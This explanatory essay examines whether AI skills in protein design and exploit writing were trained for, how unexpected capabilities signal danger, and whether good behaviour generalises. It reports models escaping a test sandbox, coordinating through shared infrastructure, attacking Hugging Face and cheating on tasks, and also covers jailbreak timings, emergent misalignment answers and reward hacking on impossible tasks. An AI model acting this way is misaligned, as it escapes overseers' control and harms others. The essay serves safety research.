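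The GPT-6 models' results varied widely on computer-scored tasks. The unreleased model succeeded in 43.7% of cases when asked to build a protein around a given structural feature, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 was about 93% accurate at predicting how a small molecule fits against a protein, while the specialised DiffDock-L was 50% accurate.

All three models did badly at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. The usual measure, the TM-score, runs from 0 to 1, and a score above about 0.5 generally means the prediction has the right overall fold. GPT-5.6 averaged 0.16, GPT-6.2 0.26 and the unreleased model 0.38, while the specialised ESMFold2 averaged 0.93.

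That weakness is slight evidence that OpenAI did not train its models heavily on pairs of sequences and structures, since such training should have made them better at this task. But the tasks differ in difficulty. Many shapes can bind to a target, whereas a sequence usually has one correct structure, so a model with a rough grasp of geometry could find a shape that binds and still fail to predict a structure from a sequence.

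### The case for and against memorisation

OpenAI makes three points against memorisation. GPT-6.2 produced working sequences for unpublished structures. For one of these structures, it wrote two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. Of the 123 redesigned minibinders that bound, 38 shared only 30% to 50% of their sequence with the original.

GPT-6.2's sequences bound in 58% of tests for known minibinders but only 13% for unpublished ones. We would expect such a gap if the model had memorised relatives of the known minibinders. The unpublished ones may also have had harder targets, since the rate for known minibinders ranged from 85% for the target MDM2 to 14% for PD-1. Researchers would need to compare published and unpublished structures of similar difficulty to separate the two explanations.

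HeadTopics relays a broader objection from the journal *Nature*, that outsiders cannot easily tell whether the models are recalling their training data or can solve new problems, because OpenAI has not disclosed the biology data it trained them on. The scientists *Nature* spoke to disagreed about how far the models understand protein biology, and UA.News adds that some suspect the models partly reproduced their training data. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, said the work proves the approach is feasible, and that key stages still need specialised systems.

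Xinming Tu's test on little-known proteins can reveal one kind of biological training data. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, collected 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea that almost nobody has written about. Famous proteins would be useless for this purpose, since papers print their sequences so often that most leading models can recite them. Tu gave each model the start of a protein and asked for the next amino acid, then repeated the test with the same amino acids in a shuffled order. The measure is:

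Sequence knowledge = accuracy on real proteins − accuracy on shuffled copies

| Model | Sequence knowledge (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B (specialised protein model) | 32.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9 |

Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its latest models on protein sequences at scale. Those models did better on protein families with more known members, as specialised protein models do, which supports this conclusion. The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2 suggests that the training data changed, but it cannot show whether anyone at Anthropic was trying to teach the models protein biology.

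The result weakens the objection that GPT-6.2 memorised a large database of protein sequences, because a model that had done so should have scored well above zero. The test covers only sequences, though, so GPT-6.2 could still have learned from published structures, descriptions of earlier designs or worked examples of protein engineering. The evidence is most consistent with training on material related to protein design, but OpenAI would have to open its records to rule out direct training.

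### Testing on items the model cannot have seen

Using the unpublished structures is an example of a contamination check, which tests whether questions or answers from the test were in the training data. A developer can also search the training data for them, usually by looking for long runs of identical words. This finds copies but misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders cannot do it without access to the data.

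Outsiders can write new questions instead and compare:

Contamination gap = score on published questions − score on new questions of equal difficulty

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned about 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models scored about the same on both sets. Contamination had therefore inflated some scores, but even the affected models had usually learned some arithmetic.

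Unpublished research can supply test questions when good ones are scarce. Kamber (2026), in *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses*, asked three Claude models to plan how to make four complex molecules. Laboratories at Stanford, Yale and Caltech had made the molecules, or were still working on them, but had not published their methods. Each model had one attempt at each molecule, without access to the chemical literature, and the professors who assessed the plans did not know which model had written which. All 12 attempts produced a complete plan, and two of the professors compared the work to that of graduate students early in their training. Some steps matched chemistry that the laboratories had used or investigated.

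The models could not have copied those laboratories' methods. But in the Yale and Caltech tests, they relied on reactions with many precedents, so they may have been recombining familiar steps. The tests involved only four molecules, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the results.

Researchers can also take away a model's sources of information during the test. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that coding agents predicted protein structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, but much less accurately without them. An agent's score with database access therefore partly measures how well it can look things up.

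Another check is to read the model's written reasoning. In the December 2026 post *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could work out a protein's fold as a human expert would, and monitored its reasoning for signs that it was remembering the answer. This method can catch a model that names the protein and recites its structure, but it can miss recall that never appears in the text.

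None of these checks shows that a skill was untargeted. When Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in real software, it could not have memorised them, but training on thousands of practice attacks against other software would have produced the same result. Tu found that the latest Claude models could also predict 56 proteins that researchers first made public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended. According to Tu, those models had been trained at large scale on protein sequences and had learned patterns that held for new ones.

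### Tracing a skill to its training examples

Training-data attribution tries to identify the examples that led to a particular output. The most direct method would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the output changed, but repeating this for billions of examples is impossible. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model:

Influence of example z = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

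Here f is the log-probability that the model gives to the output, and L(z) is its error on the training example z. The symbol ∇ means the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest, and H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the current weights. The influence is positive if training more on the example would shift the weights in a way that makes the output more likely.

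*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) approximated this calculation for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In small models, the most influential texts tended to share words with the output, while in larger models they were more often related by topic or idea. It may therefore be harder to trace a large model's skills by simply searching for matching text.

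Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones in models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The answers to factual questions often appeared in the most influential documents, but the answers to mathematical questions usually did not. The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to demonstrate a method, in formulas or code, that applied to many problems of the same type.

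Attribution could show whether the training examples that most influenced a working exploit were published attacks, security exercises or ordinary debugging. Published attacks or security exercises would point to incidental exposure or direct training, while debugging would point to generalisation from closely related tasks. But the method gives only approximate results, and it needs both the model's weights and its training data. It also works best when a few examples have a large influence. If a skill comes from small contributions by millions of documents, the top hundred may be unrepresentative. Attribution is harder for reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts, which developers would have to save and link to the tasks that prompted them.

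### Removing a domain and retraining

Removing material and retraining provides the strongest evidence, because it tests what caused the skill. Researchers train two models in the same way, except that one never sees material about the domain in question. They can then calculate how much of the skill remains:

Share remaining = (score without the material − chance score) ÷ (score with it − chance score)

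A share near 1 means other training was enough to produce the skill. A share near 0 means the skill depended on the removed material, even if the developer had never thought about it.

Researchers have mostly run this experiment to make models safer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning it during further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. If the knowledge had merely been hidden, a little training should have brought it out. However, the models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it, so a model that lacks a skill by itself may have it when connected to a search engine.

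Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports a smaller effect. Filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered the score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. About two-thirds of the margin above guessing remained (5.8 of 8.7 percentage points). Either the filter missed relevant documents or the model worked out many of the answers from other material, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

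In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that larger models filled such gaps less easily. Removing medical content from the training data token by token became more effective as the models grew. For the largest model, the effect on medical text was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of about 7,000.

These experiments suggest that specialised knowledge depends heavily on exposure to the subject. They are weaker evidence about hacking, which relies more on procedures that a model could learn from other material. Hacking material would also be hard to filter out without damaging programming skill. Retraining one of the largest models just to learn where a skill came from would be extremely expensive.

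A developer could use less compute in two ways. It could run the experiment on smaller models with the same training data, though the result may change with scale. It could also keep the pretrained model and repeat only the reinforcement learning, without the suspect tasks. This second version cannot measure the effect of security manuals in the pretraining data, but it would address the main question about Mythos Preview.

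### A checklist for outside reviewers

1. Define the skill narrowly, and get the developer's claim in its exact words. Ask whether "not trained for" covers pretraining data, worked examples and reinforcement learning tasks.
2. Request a list of training tasks and datasets, and search it for the skill and its close relatives.
3. Ask who chose to include any relevant material, and why.
4. Compare scores from before and after each stage of training.
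5. Search the training data for the test questions, then test the model on new questions of similar difficulty.
6. Record all the help the model had, including databases, specialised models and people who selected its best results.
7. Ask for a removal experiment, at least on a smaller model or for the reinforcement learning stage.
8. Place the skill on the scale and state how confident the placement is. If the developer withholds the records, write "unknown" instead of "untargeted".

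## Weighing what an unexpected capability says about danger

A reviewer who has confirmed that a skill was untargeted and unexpected still has to decide how worrying it is. The skill may be harmful in itself, as exploit writing can be, or it may be harmless but a sign that the model has harmful skills nobody has tested for. People on both sides of the debate often move between these two claims, although the evidence for them differs.

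### Why a surprise might be a warning

An unexpected skill may mean that a developer's forecasts and list of tests have gaps. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, call this the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". They argue that a general-purpose model could be good at so many tasks that testing for all of them is nearly impossible. *AI governance challenges part 1*, by the European think tank CFG, compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who do not know how many eggs there are. Testers who catch a model lying once in 100 tests know that it can lie, but they know much less if they never catch it, because a model that lies 3% of the time would still pass all 100 tests about one time in 20.

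An unexpected capability suggests that a model may have others, but how strongly depends on why testers missed it. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had taken complete control of ten fully patched programs in a test where Opus 4.6 had done far worse. Anthropic was already testing for this skill, but its tests were too easy and the gain was larger than the trend had suggested. A skill in a field that Anthropic had never tested would have been a stronger reason to suspect further unknown skills.

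A harmless surprise may also share a cause with a harmful one, as Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) argues. The paper says that a model's overall progress is much easier to predict than a particular skill, just as a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a given day. In one family of Google models, the share of generated programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, after barely changing over the previous hundredfold increase. The paper calls its examples "relatively anodyne" but warns that harmful skills could appear in the same way.

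*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, adds that capabilities tend to be correlated. For example, a model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for helping that malware avoid detection. The argument is most convincing for closely related capabilities like these. Transfer between distant domains can be weak or even negative, so a surprising capability in protein design is only weak evidence of one in hacking.

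Developers also build safeguards mainly for the dangers they have thought of. Anderljung and colleagues want safeguards that could also work against unknown dangers, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that protection is often narrow. The Institute's experts try to "jailbreak" models, or get them to answer requests they should refuse. For biological misuse, which developers defend against heavily, the experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one system and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. They often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, partly because some monitoring systems look for only one kind of request. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. In one comparison, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted.

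After Anthropic learned that its models were skilled at hacking, it gave a later model, Fable 5, classifiers that detect hacking requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. A developer cannot build such a filter for a skill it has not noticed. This is the strongest argument for concern about unexpected capabilities because it does not assume that one surprise predicts another, but it applies only if the skill could do harm.

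Some people add that skill spreads further than good behaviour does, which is a separate claim about how training affects a model's conduct.

### Objections and replies

General-purpose training is supposed to produce broad gains, so an unplanned gain can be a sign that the training worked. Companies pay for larger models partly because, as Ganguli and colleagues explain, these typically improve at many tasks at once. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Mythos #3*, the writer Patrick McKenzie similarly argued that something like Mythos Preview was unsurprising in general terms, because people knew that exploits were getting easier to produce. Mowshowitz agrees about the direction but thinks that the timing and suddenness surprised even Anthropic. These arguments are a good reason not to treat every unplanned gain as an alarm, but a developer that expects new skills without knowing which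 ones still cannot prepare for them.

Most known surprises have also been harmless, such as adding three-digit numbers and answering questions in Farsi. Some were just odd. CFG reports that when two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied with a definition of the word "distribute". But this record is less reassuring if models are approaching the level at which some skills become dangerous. Mowshowitz compares the situation to adding fuel to make a car go faster without knowing how much will make the engine explode.

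Surprise may also reflect poor forecasting. Forecasters have tended to predict too little progress, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this pattern in a 2021 contest and its follow-up. If forecasts are usually too low, nearly every new model will surprise forecasters, whether or not it is dangerous.

An all-or-nothing test can also make steady progress look surprising. Mowshowitz quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who made this point about hacking and noted that scores on the Cybench benchmark had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. Even when progress is steady, poor forecasting is a problem for a developer that relies on forecasts to decide when its safeguards must be ready.

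Gains are also uneven across fields. Mythos Preview's gains in biology were much less dramatic than those in exploit writing, but Mowshowitz reports that its score on FigQA, a test of reading figures from biology papers, rose from 75.1% to 89%, well above the 77% that human experts achieve. The AI critic Gary Marcus therefore went too far when he said that the model was "not even better at biology than the last model" and that Anthropic had tuned it to particular things. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that the skills that predict biological risk may not be the ones that predict a jump in hacking, and warns against generalising from irrelevant signals.

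Capabilities improve more evenly over longer periods. The UK AI Security Institute found rapid improvement in every domain it tested between 2023 and 2025. However, developers may have trained for each domain separately, so this does not show that gains in one domain caused gains in another. A developer with limited time should probably respond to an unexpected capability by testing closely related skills before distant ones.

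### Ladders and gates

The remaining objection is that a skill matters only if it removes a real obstacle to harm. Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because harm also depends on who uses a model and how well the target is defended. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in August 2026, turns this idea into a way of judging particular skills.

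In the CSIS account, a gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The gate's height represents how hard it is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. The actor climbs towards it on a ladder made of expertise, money, materials, equipment and access. A state or an expert starts with many more rungs than a novice. AI can add some of the missing rungs, but the actor reaches the gate only when all of them are in place.

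A skill is dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. CSIS calls it significantly dangerous if it lets more people cause the harm, or lets them cause it much faster, more reliably, more secretly or on a larger scale. How much danger a skill adds depends on who uses it, and for some actors it may add almost none.

| Field | What AI can add | What an actor may still lack |
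|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Finding flaws, writing exploits, moving through a network | A way past strong defences |
| Biology | Laboratory instructions, troubleshooting, genome design | Materials, equipment, hands-on skill |
| Nuclear weapons | Design and engineering advice | Enriched uranium, specialised facilities, a state programme |
| Propaganda | Large amounts of persuasive text | A trusted audience |

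Biology shows how much the untested steps between a capability and actual harm can matter. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. But writing a protocol is only one of those steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet.

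Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. METR (2026) notes that AI showed signs of helping with individual steps, and that the overall result surprised many experts. Forecasters can therefore overestimate the practical effect of AI while underestimating its test scores. The trial also took place in summer 2025, and models have become considerably stronger since.

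Experts already have more of the skills and equipment needed to act on a model's output. CSIS describes researchers who used specially tuned models to design thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them and recovered 16 that worked. They also needed DNA synthesis and a lot of laboratory screening, which a novice would not have.

In hacking, AI can supply far more of what an attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This removed the need for expertise, a need that had kept many people from attempting such attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that strong defences remained an obstacle.

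AI models can also carry out attacks without a human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models used a previously unknown flaw and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

The account is less useful for GPT-6's protein designs. To call that skill dangerous, a reviewer would have to name a harmful outcome, an actor and a step that the actor could not take before. Making small proteins that bind to a target does not by itself provide a path to harm. The CSIS approach works well for judging a skill that someone has found, but its main limit is that it cannot rule out a more dangerous skill in the same model that nobody has found.

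### How much more often the signal appears before danger

These arguments can be combined by comparing how often an unexpected gain in testing appears in dangerous models and in harmless ones. Here, a model is dangerous if it has a skill that could enable severe harm and its developer has no adequate safeguard against that skill. Shared causes would make unexpected gains common among dangerous models. Poor forecasting and the broad aims of training would make them common among harmless models too, which weakens them as a warning signal.

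People often consider only the dangerous cases. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this with a Californian trial in which an expert witness testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower court convicted a man who matched. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might also match, so the low chance of a random match does not show that a person who matches is unlikely to be innocent.

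Boettiger and Hastings then showed that a similar error can affect warning signs in ecology. They simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so nothing was pushing them towards collapse, and picked out 266 that died out by chance. Before these collapses, two standard warning signs (growing fluctuations and growing similarity between successive measurements) appeared more often than in the simulated populations as a whole. A researcher who looked only at collapses would have credited the signs with detecting a decline that did not exist.

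*Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found that growing variability preceded every known market crash it examined, but that variability also rose strongly on seven occasions when no crash followed. Looking only at the crashes would hide these false alarms and make the signal look perfect.

The attack on Hugging Face could mislead people in the same way. CSIS cites a timeline in which, weeks before the attack, models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on tasks. OpenAI noticed after an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. In hindsight this was a clear warning, but to know how much weight to give the next one, we would also need to know how often similar episodes led to no harm.

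Bayes' theorem combines the two frequencies with the probability of danger before anyone saw the signal:

P(danger | signal) = P(danger) × P(signal | danger) ÷ [P(danger) × P(signal | danger) + P(no danger) × P(signal | no danger)]

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A broad signal, such as any unexpected gain, appears in 80% of the dangerous models and 40% of the harmless ones. A narrower signal, such as a large unexpected gain in a skill close to serious harm, appears in 50% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones.

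| Invented figures | Broad signal | Narrow signal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models with the signal (out of 100) | 80 | 50 |
| Harmless models with the signal (out of 900) | 360 | 45 |
| Probability of danger if the signal appears | 80 ÷ 440 = 18% | 50 ÷ 95 = 53% |
| Probability of danger if it does not appear | 20 ÷ 560 = 4% | 50 ÷ 905 = 6% |

The broad signal detects more of the dangerous models, but it raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 18%, because most of the models that show it are harmless. The narrow signal raises that probability to 53% but misses half the dangerous models. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends measuring this trade-off between missed events and false alarms before relying on any warning sign.

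The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio, the ratio of its two frequencies. This is 2 for the broad signal (80 ÷ 40) and 10 for the narrow one (50 ÷ 5). Multiplying the odds of danger before the signal by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. The result also depends on the starting probability, so if only 1% of models were dangerous, even the narrow signal would raise the probability of danger to only 9%.

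*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several specified capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If we treat that as a Bayesian update, the likelihood ratio is about 5. This ratio is based on expert judgement rather than observed outcomes. The researchers also chose capabilities relevant to epidemics, so an arbitrary surprise would justify a smaller update.

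Forecasters can also say how they would interpret a result before they see it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted the results of the trial with novices and recorded in advance how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. This makes it harder to later dismiss an inconvenient result as unimportant.

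### What makes a surprise more informative

A surprise is more informative if it would rarely occur in a harmless model. Larger surprises are stronger evidence because small forecasting errors are common. A score 12 points above the forecast is weak evidence if forecasts usually miss by 10, and much stronger if they usually miss by two. Reviewers should measure size on a scale that does not exaggerate small improvements, which all-or-nothing scoring of exploits can do. A larger gain is also more likely to get an actor past a gate.

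Testing errors weaken the evidence because they produce surprises in harmless and dangerous models alike. Suppose errors such as unequal time limits or leaked test questions falsely trigger the narrow signal in 5% of models, independently of everything else. The signal would then appear in 52.5% of dangerous models and 9.75% of harmless ones, and the probability of danger after seeing it would fall from 53% to 37%. Repeating the test under the same conditions as for earlier models could reverse much of that drop.

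A skill that nobody trained for is no more dangerous than the same skill produced by deliberate training, but it makes it more likely that the model has made other unplanned gains. A skill the developer trained for has an obvious explanation, so it gives little reason to suspect hidden ones.

How strongly an unexpected capability indicates danger probably depends most on how close the skill is to a path to harm. Unexpected skill at taking over computers is stronger evidence of danger than unexpected skill at Sudoku, because far fewer harmless models will develop it. But the closer a skill is to the harm, the less time its appearance leaves for a response. When Mythos Preview wrote working exploits, testers were already observing a dangerous capability, not an early sign of one.

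A surprise that recurs across models is less likely to be a fluke of one training run or one test. How much each repetition adds depends on how independent the models are. Starting from 10%, one broad signal would raise the probability of danger to 18%, and a second, independent signal would raise it to 31%. If the second signal always accompanied the first, the probability would stay at 18%. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although capabilities are probably highly correlated. Mythos 5's strong hacking results are only modest extra evidence, since the same company built it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was also above the hacking trend, is a better check, though the two companies may use similar methods and data.

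By these standards, Mythos Preview's exploit writing was a far more informative surprise than GPT-6's protein design. The jump in skill was large, closely tied to harm and visible in several sets of tests, and other models have since shown similar skill. However, outsiders cannot confirm that it arose without targeted training. It justified serious concern about hacking but was much weaker evidence about biological weapons, where the required skills and remaining obstacles are different.

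### The missing records

No dataset yet gives the real frequencies for dangerous and harmless models. Flood forecasters can check their models against past floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes AI risk models try to anticipate have not happened, and that near misses are poorly documented. Databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI helped to find or exploit them. As more attackers use AI in ways that outsiders cannot see, estimating what they could do without it will also become harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited for most risks.

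A useful dataset would include every major model, not just those that caused alarm. For each one, it would record:

- dated forecasts from before training, with probabilities for particular skills
- test results, along with the tools, time and prompts that testers used
- whether the developer trained for each skill or its close relatives
- which obstacle to harm the skill weakened, and for whom
- what safeguards were in place when the skill appeared
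- incidents and near misses over a fixed period afterwards, including AI's part in them, and cases where nothing happened

Anyone compiling a record of unexpected capabilities would need to define "unexpected" and "dangerous" in advance, or they might apply the labels more readily to models that later caused trouble. They would also need to include models that caused no trouble. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) tests whether a proposed warning sign distinguishes honey bee colonies that collapse from those that survive, and concludes that it does not give beekeepers a warning they could act on. That test required data on the surviving colonies.

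Even good records would leave a lot of uncertainty for years, because there may be few dangerous cases to count. If a signal appeared in eight of the first ten such cases, the true rate could be from about 44% to 97%. Boettiger and Hastings favour repeated experiments, which avoid the bias of studying only past disasters. AI researchers could train many small models and count how often an unexpected gain precedes a harmless stand-in for danger, such as success on a simulated attack. Developers could use the results to make a first estimate of the ratio, but they would still have to judge how well it applies to much larger models and to harm outside the laboratory.

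## Testing whether good behaviour spreads along with skill

Developers train models to be honest, accept correction and refuse dangerous requests, but only in situations they have thought of. When a model gains a skill in an unplanned domain, the danger depends partly on whether this training carries over. A model that learned to be cautious when answering medical questions might be just as cautious with a new ability to break into computers. If it isn't, the developer has a capable model with untested behaviour in a domain where safeguards are probably weak. Researchers call a model aligned if it behaves as its developers intend, and misaligned otherwise.

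### The "sharp left turn"

In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that skill will spread further than good behaviour. The AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* describes the scenario he named, in which an AI's capabilities generalise across many domains but the alignment it showed earlier in training does not. The argument can be set out like this:

1. At some point in training, an AI system will become capable in many domains at once, including domains its developers did not train it for.
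2. The methods that made it behave well in familiar domains will not make it behave well in the new ones.
3. Developers will not be able to notice and correct the problem in time.
4. Therefore, the system will competently pursue aims that its developers did not intend.

Soares supports the second premise mainly by arguing that a learner gets feedback on mistakes in skill but not on mistakes in goals. A program with a bug crashes and a false belief leads to failed predictions, which pushes the learner towards sound methods in every domain. But a system with the wrong goal can succeed at everything it attempts without ever being corrected. Soares also compares AI training with human evolution.

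Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda replied that developers may be able to predict such a turn, which challenges the third premise. Forecasts based on smaller models could give developers time to test a model's behaviour before a new skill is strong enough to do harm, though this works best for skills that someone has already identified.

Beren Millidge challenges the second premise, arguing that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. People write about their values constantly, so a model learns a lot about them in pretraining. Judging whether an outcome is good is also usually easier than bringing it about. On this view, developers only have to point the model at a concept it already has, and that concept will apply in new domains too. The main weakness of this argument is that a model can understand human values without acting on them. It could use its knowledge of what people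 approve of simply to get high marks.

Researchers can test part of the second premise by changing a model's behaviour in one domain and measuring its behaviour in others, much as they measure the transfer of skills.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

The best-known experiment of this kind found that bad behaviour can spread very far. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

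It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It told a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for expired pills, and said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this "emergent misalignment". On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Another model graded the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones.

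The control datasets help to show what caused the change:

| Further training for GPT-4o | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | 20% misaligned answers |
| Secure code for similar requests | No similar misalignment |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for teaching | No similar misalignment |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | More compliance with such requests, but no similar broad misalignment |
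| Number sequences from a model told to be evil | Misaligned answers, most often when the question resembled the training format |
| Number sequences from a model without that instruction | Almost no misaligned answers |

The third row is the most informative because it uses the same code as the first, so the content of the answers cannot be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent behind the answers. A malicious assistant would slip a flaw into a stranger's program, so training on such answers may make the model more like a malicious assistant in general. Other researchers found internal features that support this idea. Such training strengthens one feature linked to a "toxic persona", which then becomes active on unrelated questions.

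Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a Qwen model that had only been pretrained, so it does not depend on a company's earlier safety training. They tested another Qwen model every ten steps during training. Its coding behaviour began to change before step 40, which is roughly when its answers to other questions diverged from those of a model trained on secure code, and it kept changing afterwards. Stopping early would therefore not reliably have kept the coding habit while avoiding the misalignment.

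More capable models were more susceptible. The effect was nearly absent in weaker recent models and rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1. This suggests that conduct generalises more widely as models improve, contrary to the second premise, but also that a small amount of bad data can do more damage in more capable models.

The training made GPT-4o more likely to give harmful advice that it could already have written, so none of this is a gain in ability. Most of the tests were short conversations, and Betley and colleagues caution that the tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

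### Rewarding good behaviour in one domain

If a few thousand bad examples can make a model worse in general, good examples might make it better. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that some people in AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, saw emergent misalignment as hopeful for this reason.

OpenAI tested the idea in 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote conversations to exercise 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, across 12 domains. They trained two models by reinforcement learning with the same amount of computing power. One was trained on OpenAI's standard mixture of tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mixture with the new conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits.

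The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. It did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real user data, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The smaller gain may mean that the model behaves best when a situation looks like a test, but the two sets of tests also differ in other ways.

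A stricter version of the experiment used only health conversations for the 5%, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. On a test of whether models cheat when given impossible coding tasks, the score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where a higher score means less cheating. The score on a misalignment test based on the work of Betley and colleagues rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could easily be chance. In the opposite experiment, a model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health tests.

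Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **The conversations themselves.** They kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven.
- **More refusals.** Refusals on the alignment tests rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, which could make a model look safer. But among questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.
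- **Lost ability.** The trait-trained model scored 76.2% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for the other model, and 30.5% instead of 23.4% on a software engineering test.

Some of the improvement in conduct could follow from the improvement in skill, because a model that is better at programming has less need to cheat on a programming test. But this cannot explain the result on impossible tasks, which no model can pass without cheating.

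The tests may also be more similar to the training than they appear. Truthfulness about a medical study and honesty about a failed program belong to different domains but may draw on the same tendency. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this as part of their hypothesis. Yet across a range of OpenAI models, they found that scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated (0.107 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This suggests that good behaviour is not a single quality, so a developer can't measure it in one setting and assume it holds in others.

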